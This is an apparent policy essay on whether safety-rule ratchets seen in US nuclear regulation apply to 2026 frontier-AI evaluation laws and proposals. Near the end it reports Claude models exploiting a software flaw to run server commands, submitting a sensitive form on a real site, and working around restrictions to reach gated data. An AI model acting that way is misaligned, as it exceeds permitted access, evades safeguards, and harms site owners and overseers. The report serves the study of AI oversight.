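The Commission did order the stronger vent, although the vent had also failed the numerical test at the best estimate of accident frequency. NRC's *All Operating Boiling-Water Reactor Licensees With Mark I And Mark II Containments* (2013) describes it as a "cost-justified substantial safety improvement", citing qualitative benefits such as defence in depth and better control of hydrogen. The agency had also justified a 2011 rule on emergency planning qualitatively, according to a list of earlier rules compiled by its staff. Such arguments can be sound, since some benefits are hard to price, but they make it easier for the agency to approve what it already wants.

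Two years later the staff changed their minds. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, told the commissioners that a more detailed risk assessment had found a lower accident frequency. It had also found that pumping in water from outside would prevent many containment failures, and that some releases would bypass a filter. The risk of fatal cancer was already less than a tenth of the NRC's safety goal, so filters could not count as a substantial improvement. In August 2015 the Commission ended the rulemaking and left the 2013 order in place. Barr, Basu and colleagues (2018) published the analysis as a technical report, *Technical Basis for the Containment Protection and Release Reduction Rulemaking*.

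Filters on all 31 reactors would have cost about $440 million more than the stronger vents. Rejecting them was reasonable if the main purpose of regulation is to prevent deaths. But Satorius acknowledged that filters would reduce the area of uninhabitable land and the number of people affected for years. The safety goals measure only deaths, and early evacuation prevents most of those, so a filter can appear to have almost no value under the goals even if it would let thousands of people go home sooner. Under the backfit rule, a requirement's value includes only the kinds of benefit that the NRC decides to count.

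### Reviews of existing rules

Somebody has to look for existing requirements before they can be removed. A 1980 law gives American agencies ten years to review each rule that significantly affects small businesses, and presidents since Jimmy Carter have ordered wider reviews. Some AI bills also contain review clauses.

In *Reexamining Regulations* (2014), the Government Accountability Office found that 22 agencies had completed 246 reviews under President Obama's programme, and that more than 90% led to some change in the text. The changes included clarifications as well as repeals. Agencies had mostly chosen which rules to review, and an agency with that choice can appear active by reviewing rules that matter little.

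The NRC's removal of its hydrogen recombiner requirement shows how a careful review can work. Many plants had to have these devices, which slowly turn hydrogen into water after an accident. Later research showed that the amount of hydrogen they could handle posed little danger, while a core melt would produce hydrogen much faster than they could remove it. The NRC asked what would protect the public without recombiners, and in 2003 it dropped the requirement but kept the measures that deal with large amounts of hydrogen, such as filling some containments with nitrogen. In the 1990s, it had relaxed containment leak test requirements after a similar search for requirements that were "marginal to safety".

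Reviews like these target low-value rules and check for lost protection, but they are slow and depend on an agency using staff time to look for its own mistakes.

### Sunset clauses

Under a sunset clause, a rule expires unless somebody renews it. This reverses the usual advantage of existing rules by requiring supporters to act to keep them.

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, aimed at state agencies, and about three dozen states soon followed. Several later suspended or repealed their laws because the reviews took a lot of work and closed few agencies of any importance. Renewal can easily become a formality, but it can also be useful. For example, Congress has to renew the 1992 drug-fee law every five years and can revise the FDA's targets each time.

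The opposite danger is that a useful rule expires by accident. Under a federal programme that began in 2007, about 3,200 American facilities with dangerous chemicals had to maintain security plans against terrorist attack. Inspectors were still finding at least one security gap in more than a third of their visits. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409–1 to extend the programme, but one senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Congress ran out of time, and the sunset clause ended the whole programme, although nobody had shown that the plans were useless.

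In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14270, which directs energy regulators, including the NRC, to attach expiry dates to many of their rules. An agency can extend a rule for up to five years at a time if it finds, after public comment, that the rule is worth keeping. The order exempts permitting systems that Congress has authorised, so it may not apply to much of reactor licensing. The required finding could make agencies assess each rule's value, but an agency with hundreds of rules expiring together would have to rush its reviews or let good rules lapse.

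A sunset clause by itself makes a rule expire regardless of its value. A legislature could make the clause safer by requiring an evaluation well before the expiry date and keeping the rule in force until the evaluation is finished.

### Rule budgets

Some governments limit the total number of requirements instead of examining each rule. In 2001 British Columbia set out to cut its regulatory requirements by a third in three years. Officials counted every step that a law or regulation obliged people to take, and ministries had to remove two requirements for each new one. The province exceeded its target. But a duty to fill in a box on a form counted the same as a duty to fence off a dangerous machine, and the target didn't require anyone to measure the protection lost.

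Britain limited the cost of rules to business rather than the number of rules. From 2011, under a policy called "one in, one out", a department that imposed a cost on business had to save business an equal amount elsewhere. The required saving rose to twice the cost in 2013 and three times the cost in 2016. An independent committee checked the estimates of cost to business, but departments did not have to offset lost benefits to the public.

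In January 2017 President Trump ordered agencies to identify two rules for repeal for every new one and to keep the total added cost at zero or below. The White House soon announced that agencies had removed 22 rules for each one they added. It counted 67 deregulatory actions of any size but only the three new rules that were significant. President Biden revoked the order in 2021, and President Trump issued a stricter one in January 2025 that required ten repeals for every new rule.

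Rules A to D from the first section show which rules a regulator would repeal under a budget. Suppose the regulator wants to add a rule that costs 25 and must repeal two others that together cost at least 25.

| Rules repealed | Cost saved | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 70 |
| C and D | 120 | 6 |

Both choices satisfy the budget. A conscientious regulator would repeal C and D, and companies would probably push for the same choice, since those rules cost them the most. But if rule D removed 400 units of harm instead of 1, it would cost the same and companies would have the same reasons to oppose it. A budget based on cost is better than one based on the number of rules because it directs attention to expensive rules, but it treats those that work the same as those that don't.

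Budgets can also discourage new rules that people need. In June 2017 a fire spread up the flammable cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, and killed 72 people. In 2013, after an earlier fire in another block had killed six, a coroner had recommended that the government review its fire-safety guidance, but the review was still unfinished when Grenfell Tower burned. The public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the pressure to deregulate had so dominated the responsible department that officials ignored or delayed even matters affecting the safety of life. The minister in charge at the time had told the inquiry that building regulations were exempt from the deregulation policy, but the inquiry rejected this evidence.

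The budget was only one cause of the Grenfell fire. The inquiry also blamed dishonest manufacturers, incompetent contractors and weak testing. But the fire is still a serious warning about applying a budget to safety rules, because an official who must repeal two rules before fixing a known danger has a reason to delay.

### Executive Order 14300

The NRC is now trying to remove requirements much faster than it did in any of its earlier reviews. Executive Order 14300, signed by President Trump on 23 May 2025, directs the agency to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reports that the NRC has since proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules. The proposed end of ALARA is part of the same effort. The NRC expected to miss the order's November 2026 deadline for final rules.

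The order opens almost all requirements to revision, not only low-value ones, so whether the NRC filters them by value depends on how it carries out each change. Its guidelines call for it to find that the public will still have adequate protection after a requirement is relaxed, and it has to consider public comments. Its decision to keep the linear no-threshold model suggests real scrutiny, at least on that question.

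Revising rules quickly creates a problem even if the NRC examines every change carefully. If three independent safeguards each fail 10% of the time, an accident gets past all of them once in 1,000 attempts. Removing any one safeguard raises this to 1 in 100, an increase of 0.9 percentage points. If two teams each propose to remove a different safeguard and each assumes the other two will remain, their estimated increases add up to 1.8 points. Removing both safeguards actually increases the risk by 9.9 points. The NRC therefore needs to assess related changes together, which is harder when it is revising dozens of rules at once.

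Any effect on safety will take years to show, and the changes may not last that long. The order also directs the NRC to set clearer limits on design changes during construction, but Pielke points out that Congress has not written those limits into law, so a later administration could reconsider them.

### Reusing evidence from government reactors

One change under the order reduces the work of showing that a reactor is safe without lowering the standard it has to meet. The Energy Department and the military can authorise their own demonstration reactors without an NRC licence. A company that later wants to sell power from the same design has to convince the NRC that its safety features work. A final rule issued in 2026 explicitly lets the company rely on the earlier authorisation, provided that the reactor has been tested and has shown that it can function safely.

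Previously, an applicant with an innovative design could show that its safety features worked either through analysis, test programmes and operating experience, or by testing a prototype. The new rule also lets it use the earlier authorisation, so it doesn't have to repeat work that government reviewers have already examined. The executive order goes further and says the NRC should look only at risks from the new use, not those the other agency has addressed.

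But an authorisation is not a licence. The applicant still has to prove two things:

- **The old evidence satisfies the NRC's rules.** The applicant must identify which parts of the authorisation meet which requirements. This matters because the Energy Department has its own standards, which no longer include ALARA.
- **Anything that has changed is also safe.** This covers changes to the design, how it functions, the hazards, the site, and the assumptions behind the original safety analysis.

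Suppose the Energy Department authorises a small reactor at a remote site in Idaho, and a company wants to build a version with twice the power near a town on the coast. Tests of the fuel at the original temperature might still apply in full, but the company would need new evidence that the cooling system can handle the extra heat, and a new analysis of floods and the surrounding population.

A successful demonstration is also limited evidence about rare failures. If a shutdown system works in all 100 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The applicant can use those tests to show that the system works, but needs other evidence to show that it fails only once in 10,000 attempts. If the NRC also treated the authorisation as proof of that failure rate, the rule would weaken protection as well as reduce paperwork.

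### Value or count

| Procedure | What it selects | Check for lost protection |
|---|---|---|
| Backfit rule | New requirements with small benefits or excessive cost | Built in, but limited to the benefits the NRC counts |
| Review of past rules | Low-value rules, if the agency chooses well | Depends on the review; thorough for hydrogen recombiners |
| Sunset clause | Any rule that reaches its date | None unless the law requires an evaluation |
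| Budget by count | Any rule, often the easiest to repeal | None in British Columbia's target |
| Budget by cost | Expensive rules, useful or not | None in Britain's offsets |
| Executive Order 14300 | Almost all NRC rules | Varies with each rulemaking |
| Reuse of evidence | Duplicated proof | The applicant must show that the evidence still applies |

Only the backfit rule, a well-run review and the reuse of evidence filter requirements by value. Sunset clauses and budgets press a regulator to remove requirements, which the backfit rule doesn't do, but they need a separate test to decide which ones. A regulator could combine them by setting a deadline for reviewing each requirement and allowing removal only after an estimate of the protection that would be lost. The NRC already does this kind of analysis, but usually only when a plant asks for relief.

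## What AI evaluation mandates require in 2026

The laws that require developers to evaluate frontier models date from 2024 to 2026, so regulators have had little time to accumulate tests or remove any. But the laws already set who chooses the tests, which will largely determine how easy a test is to drop. Most of the laws are management-based, meaning that the developer must write, publish and follow a safety plan that specifies which tests to run.

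*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, compares nine sets of rules for frontier AI as they stood in June 2026, including American bills, European guidance and voluntary commitments by companies. Under all nine, developers write a safety plan, assess the model's risks, reduce them, and publish the plan, often with sensitive details removed. The rules differ much more over which models, risks and incidents they cover.

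### Laws in Europe and three American states

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | US voluntary framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What to test | "Systemic" risks, including large-scale manipulation | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks | Catastrophic risks | Hacking ability |
| How often | Before release; yearly review of the plan | With each new model; yearly review of the plan | Regular review of the plan | Regular review of the plan | Before release |
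| Who checks | Outside evaluators under the Code, with exceptions | The developer | The developer | An independent third party | The federal government |
| Fixed in statute | Four broad duties | Plan, publication, incident reports | Plan, publication, incident reports | The same, plus outside checks | Nothing |
| Who can change the tests | The developer, within the Code | The developer, with published reasons | The developer | The developer, subject to outside checks | The White House and its agencies |
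| Expiry | None | None | None reported | None reported | None reported, but a president can withdraw it |
| Status | In force | In force | Signed December 2025 | Approved in 2026 | Finished August 2026 |

The AI Act places four extra duties on developers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft and tampering. The Act includes little detail on how to meet these duties. That detail is in the Code of Practice, which developers sign voluntarily and can use to show compliance.

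A developer that signs the Code must use outside evaluators unless its model is similar to one already considered safe enough, or it can't find a qualified one. The first exception spares developers from paying repeatedly for the same reassurance. Industry complained that the requirement went beyond the Act, which lets developers do the evaluations themselves. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group that drafted the Code's technical safety measures, argued that companies should not "grade their own homework".

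California's SB 53 doesn't name a single test. A large developer's plan must explain how it assesses catastrophic risks, and the developer must follow the plan. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. A developer can therefore drop a test that has stopped being informative without asking anyone's permission, but it can drop a useful one just as easily. It only has to disclose whether it used outside evaluators. (CSIS gives January 2027 as the law's start date, but other accounts treat it as already in force.)

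New York's RAISE Act began as a stricter bill and ended up close to SB 53. Illinois went further than either by requiring third-party evaluation.

All three states define a catastrophe as an event with more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the European rules, a single death or a violation of fundamental rights can be a serious incident. European regulators can therefore expect far more reports, most of them about much smaller harms.

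### Which models the laws cover

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had at least $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The AI Act's strictest duties begin at 10²⁵ operations, and the European AI Office can add smaller models that it considers dangerous. As of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that three models exceeded 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen others fell between the two thresholds. The true numbers may be higher, because outsiders can only estimate how much computing power developers use.

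Fixed thresholds cover more models as developers use more computing power. If a developer's largest model used 10²⁵ operations in 2026 and each year's model used three times as many as the last, its 2029 model would pass 10²⁶. California's revenue test would still exempt the developer if its business remained small.

The thresholds can also miss dangerous models. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. An early version of SB 53 would have had the state's attorney general report such dangers to the legislature, but legislators removed that provision. The AI Office can act more quickly because it can designate a model without a new law, but this also makes it easier for the office to widen the mandate.

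### Voluntary federal tests

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model reported to have found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House then considered requiring developers to prove such models safe before release, but settled on a voluntary scheme in an executive order of 2 June. Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the order.

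Trump's AI executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). It gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

The administration finished the testing framework by its 1 August deadline. The framework covers the hacking abilities of advanced models, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). But the White House would not disclose its contents or say when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In September the framework was still secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.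 While it stays secret, outsiders can't count the tests, compare them with those in state law, or tell whether the government drops one.

Developers may also be under more pressure to cooperate than the word "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June the government used export controls to bar non-US citizens from using Mythos or Fable, another Anthropic model. A developer deciding whether to cooperate with the tests knows that the government has other ways to restrict its products.

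### Bills before Congress

Congress had passed no frontier AI law by 2 December 2026. It had three main proposals to consider.

| Proposal | Main duties | Who would check | Who could change the requirements | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Incident reports, among others | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Not settled | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Published safety plans, incident reports | Licensed private auditors, for the very largest developers | Commerce Department, by rule | Introduced 23 July 2026; sent to two committees |
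| Senate draft | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Still in dispute | Not settled | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models. It has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release.

The FRONTIER Act, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, grew out of the Great American AI Act draft. Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, reports that it would apply above 10²⁶ operations, a threshold the Commerce Department could adjust. The department would also set the minimum contents of a safety plan and decide who may audit it. This would make the requirements easier to tighten or loosen than if Congress set them in the statute, so whether they ratchet would depend largely on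 how officials used this power.

The Senate draft is the only one of the three known to include a power to block a model's release. A developer could challenge a block in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. The negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. The bill would also override state AI laws.

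Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders have joined calls for a bill and that the Senate leader's office has promised comprehensive legislation. The House's plans are still more intentions than provisions. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the president to veto anything Congress passes.

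### OpenAI's blueprint

In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress copy the main duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law, then override state laws on the same risks. Developers would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, publish safety plans and reports, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and hire an independent auditor every year. OpenAI calls the state laws a foundation and not an endpoint. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organisation, reviews each provision of the proposal.

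The main addition is a compulsory CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models, which would start once CAISI had enough expertise and staff. It would work as follows:

1. CAISI tests the model and its safeguards within a deadline set by law.
2. It recommends improvements but cannot approve or block the release.
3. The developer decides whether to release the model, and publishes the findings and its response.
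4. If CAISI misses the deadline, the developer may release the model without penalty.

The blueprint also calls for clear thresholds to determine when a new version of a model needs another evaluation. Without them, developers might have to repeat the whole process for every small update.

Khan thinks the power to ignore the findings makes the mandatory evaluation closer to an advisory one. Disclosure and liability might be enough for most harms, but neither can undo a catastrophe. The deadline also weakens the mandate when CAISI is busiest. The FDA's deadlines for drug reviews work differently, because a late review embarrasses the agency but the drug still has to wait. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late.

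Khan's other main concern is that Congress could override state laws before CAISI's tests and auditors are ready. Congress could act in a day, but CAISI might need years to develop the tests and certify the auditors. For some risks, including loss of control and recursive self-improvement (AI speeding up its own development), there is no agreed way to measure progress. If Congress acted first, developers could face a period with no working rules, and protection would be lost even though nobody had chosen that on its merits.

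CAISI would develop its methods with the developers. Some cooperation is unavoidable because the companies have most of the expertise, but whoever designs the tests effectively decides what counts as dangerous. Khan recommends that CAISI publish its methods, have outsiders validate them and keep the final say. Khan also doubts that the United States needs a new industry of private auditors, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government could do the assessments itself.

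### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic (2026) published its framework eight days after OpenAI's. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

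A developer would publish a safety plan and certify each year that it had followed the plan. Every six months, it would publish a report on the overall risk from its models, including any substantially riskier ones it used only internally. It would also publish a "system card", a summary of a model's tests and abilities, when it released a model that was materially more capable in one of the four areas or had materially weaker safeguards. A routine update would not need a new card.

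Within six months of the law's enactment, each developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator with access to its best models and the unredacted risk report. The evaluator would say in a published review whether it agreed with the developer's main conclusions. To stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

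Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic thinks there should ultimately be a way to block or deter the release of dangerous models. It offers a range of options and doesn't insist on one. In the main one, a government agency could act if it found any of these violations:

- The developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
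- The risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

The agency could then fine the developer, stop it from releasing further models until it corrected the violation, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use.

Anthropic proposes several limits on the agency's discretion, which legislators could combine. Legislators could allow the agency to act only on the listed violations, not on its own view of the risk. They could also require it to sue the developer and persuade a court to impose the remedy, with temporary measures for imminent dangers. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could appeal through fast judicial review.

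These limits would make it hard for an official to block a model because of a political grudge or a vague suspicion. They are less effective at stopping the agency from gradually expecting more, because "too little time" and "qualified enough" have no fixed meaning. Suppose an evaluator spends four weeks on a model in the first year, and the agency calls this inadequate after an incident. Evaluators would then take six weeks to be safe, and six weeks would become the new minimum without any change in the law.

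The limits also concern penalties, while a ratchet would more likely develop through new requirements. At least once a year, an agency would review which developers the law covers, and Anthropic expects the covered risks and the requirements to need adjustment. But the proposed obligations include no cost test like the one in the NRC's backfit rule and no date on which an evaluation would lapse. Anthropic says risk reports may need to become more frequent if AI progress accelerates, but doesn't mention making them less frequent.

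### Amodei's plan and the "regulatory capture" objection

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take. He thought binding rules would be premature because detailed laws might create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements", so Anthropic supported transparency laws first. By June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, in which the government could block unsafe models.

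The plan grew over the next five months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements for legislation, which Stanton describes in more detail:

- **Risk assessments** whenever a developer starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents.
- **Compulsory testing** by the government or by organisations it licenses. The government could block internal training and use as well as releases, under a defined administrative process.
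- **Embedded evaluators** at every frontier developer, with "roughly employee-like access" to its safety practices.
- **A waiting period** before a much more capable model may help to build its successors.
- **A limit on the pace** at which AI capabilities advance across the industry.

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) puts the waiting period at 60 to 90 days. The law would therefore require a wait four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic already waits voluntarily. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment.

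A fixed waiting period becomes a greater burden as AI development speeds up, even if no one amends the rule. If a developer produces a much more capable model every six months, a wait of 60 to 90 days takes up a third to a half of the interval. If it produces one every three months, the same wait takes up two thirds to all of it. Amodei may intend this, since the purpose is to slow AI's contribution to its own development.

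David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules their smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow. He argues that the costs are fixed and that big laboratories can absorb them, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that build many small custom models could not. VandeHei and Allen add that safety advocates have long worried about small models too, especially ones that anybody can download and modify.

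Compliance costs of $10 million a year would be 2% of revenue for a developer earning $500 million and 0.02% for one earning $50 billion, so Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large companies. But SB 53, the RAISE Act and Anthropic's June framework all exempt small developers. A start-up that adapts an existing model for hospitals would have no compliance costs under any of them. Sacks's objection is stronger for a company about to cross the exemption threshold, which would have to pay the whole cost at once. Khan describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint as a tollbooth at that threshold.

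Large companies could also capture the rules by shaping the tests. In Khan's words, "A neutral statute sitting on industry-authored benchmarks is, in effect, an industry regime." A high revenue threshold does not prevent this, and might make it worse by leaving only the largest developers involved in shaping the tests.

*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. Liability avoids a growing list of compulsory tests because each developer decides which precautions are worth paying for. But it works only if the developer can pay for the harm. A company with $20 billion in assets has no more financial reason to avoid causing $500 billion of damage than to avoid causing $20 billion.

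Amodei answers the argument for self-regulation by saying that one careless developer is enough to endanger the public. On 29 September 2026 the leading laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, but nobody can compel them to follow it. According to Amodei, the accord recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

### What evaluations cost

The clearest cost figure is for the government. Khan calculates that the Great American AI Act draft implies roughly $100 million a year for CAISI. If CAISI spent all of that on testing, and five developers each released four models a year that needed it, this would come to $5 million per model. Running the tests uses little computing power compared with training a model. Khan expects the harder problems to be recruiting experts whom AI companies can pay much more, and building secure computers for classified work.

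Developers' own spending is harder to estimate. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint leaves open who would pay for compliance, and Anthropic's proposed obligations include no cost estimate. Sacks's argument about fixed costs, as VandeHei and Allen report it, doesn't include a figure either. SB 53 requires developers to publish their risk assessments but not the cost of those assessments.

Delaying a model's release may cost a developer more than testing it. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, and testing it costs $5 million. If the government's 30-day review starts only after the developer has finished its own work, the developer loses $150 million in revenue, 30 times the cost of the tests. If the review runs alongside the developer's final checks, the developer may lose almost nothing. Letting reviewers start early could therefore save more than removing half the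 tests.

Overlap between jurisdictions adds another burden. Suppose a model helps criminals shut down part of a power grid, and every jurisdiction treats this as a reportable incident. The developer must report it within two days under the European Code, 72 hours in New York, and 15 days in California and Illinois. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The developer could send everyone a report on the first day, so different deadlines alone are a small burden. Different definitions of an incident are harder to satisfy, since the same event may count under the European Code but not in California.

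Duplicate evaluations would be much more expensive than duplicate reports. Suppose an evaluation costs $5 million and writing up the results for one government costs $200,000. If five governments accept the same evaluation, the developer pays $6 million in total. If each requires its own, the developer pays $26 million and may learn little more. The existing laws are closer to the first case, because they mostly share the same core duties and let the developer choose its tests. But Khan warns that they don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats, so even combining them into one federal law would take a lot of work.

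These figures are too limited to show whether the burden on developers is growing faster than protection. We would also need to know what developers spend on each test, how many people work on it, how many days it delays release, and how often the results lead a developer to change something.

### Requirements added and dropped

Legislators have dropped many AI evaluation requirements from bills before passing them, as CSIS documents. If these mandates had already begun to ratchet, we would expect legislators to add requirements and keep them instead.

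| Law | Dropped before the final version | Added or kept |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Compulsory outside evaluation; the attorney general's role in covering smaller developers | Loss of control as a covered risk; a lower death threshold for catastrophes |
| New York RAISE Act | Compulsory outside evaluation; whistleblower protection; special rules for models trained on the outputs of larger ones | Loss of control; the lower death threshold; 24-hour reports of imminent danger |
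| Illinois SB 315 | | Compulsory outside evaluation |

The vetoed SB 1047 would have gone furthest. It would have required a "kill switch", the ability to shut a model down completely, and imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York revives the kill switch. CSIS concludes that the heaviest proposals failed and that the requirements that became law resemble what companies already do.

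This shows that industry can resist new requirements, but nearly all of these laws are too new to show whether regulators will remove old requirements.

In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. The speed suggests that he acted on a general opposition to AI regulation more than on a judgement about whether the reports were useful. So a president can easily end an evaluation duty that rests on an executive order, but one reversal after an election doesn't show that regulators will remove useless tests one at a time.

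Legislators and officials have also postponed requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by up to 16 months, but the proposal kept the duty to evaluate frontier models in place. US Senator Ted Cruz cancelled a committee session that was due before the August 2026 recess to work on child safety first.

Developers have loosened their own policies as well. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability under its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs its safety testing. It also said it might relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place first. These changes matter more when a law such as SB 53 relies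 on the developer's own plan, because weakening the plan also weakens the developer's legal duty. Anthropic's later waiting period and its use of embedded evaluators show that company policies can tighten too.

No requirement ratchet is visible yet. Legal duties have grown since 2024, and the proposals of 2026 are stricter than the laws of 2025, but the record so far shows that governments and companies can also drop evaluation requirements quickly, sometimes without explaining what protection would be lost.

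The overlap between jurisdictions could still produce a ratchet later. A developer that sells the same model everywhere has to run a test as long as any government requires it. Suppose five governments require a test that has become useless, and each has an 80% chance of dropping it within five years. If they decide independently, the chance that all five drop it is about one in three. Governments often copy each other, which would make it more likely that all five drop the test. A single federal law would also help within the United States, but only if Congress waited to override state laws until the federal tests worked.

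## Whether the ratchet argument applies to AI

The evaluation mandates are so new that anyone who predicts a ratchet in AI has to argue from the record of other safety rules. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. The public will blame AI regulators for accidents, but not for tests that waste money.
2. Tests that enter the law early will therefore stay there after they stop being informative.
3. Complying with them will take effort away from better safety work and favour large companies.
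4. Legislatures should therefore delay evaluation mandates or keep them minimal.

The recommendation needs support of its own. Even if early mandates do accumulate useless tests, having no mandate could cost more.

### What carries over from nuclear power

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The works on domestic safety mostly treat the regulators of nuclear power and other high-risk industries as models to adapt. Hatz adds that a comparison can also serve as a warning, even between very different technologies. The ratchet argument is such a warning, but it applies to AI only if the causes of rising nuclear costs also exist there.

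One of the main causes of the ratchet in nuclear regulation mostly doesn't apply to AI. The clearest waste in American nuclear construction came from rules that changed while plants were half built. A developer that learns of a new test halfway through training a model can run the test at the end without undoing any finished work. But a new rule about how to train the model would be more like the nuclear case, since the developer might have to start training again.

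Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, points to another difference. Inspectors can visit a uranium enrichment plant and count its material, but anyone who has a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can copy them in seconds. This limits how far one country's mandate can control AI worldwide, but it matters less for whether that country's own tests accumulate.

### Evidence that the hazard is growing

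A reactor poses much the same hazard from year to year, but each new AI model may be more dangerous than the last. Rule D in the first section cost 80 per unit of harm prevented, when the public would pay only 10. If the hazard doubled every year and D kept removing the same share of it, the cost per unit would halve each year and reach 10 after three years. D would then be worth its cost, and a regulator who had repealed it would have to bring it back.

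The best recent evidence on the speed of AI progress is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. It guesses that AI's contribution to the research accounts for about 80% of the acceleration.

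Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate based on test scores fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times the earlier rate.

Faster progress also doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

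People who accept METR's figures still disagree about what comes next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, and thinks a simple extrapolation leads to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between tasks a computer can mark and open-ended ones. In their trial, expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers AI agents had written.

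Evidence about behaviour is more direct but harder to generalise from. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes what its Claude models did during tests and everyday work at the company. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal, and less serious than that of the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September. These examples show that the hazard now includes models acting on the outside world in ways nobody asked for, but not how often this happens or whether it is becoming more common.

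On balance the hazard is probably growing, so regulators may be right to require more protection overall. But that doesn't justify keeping a hacking test on which every new model gets full marks.

### Pressure on AI regulators

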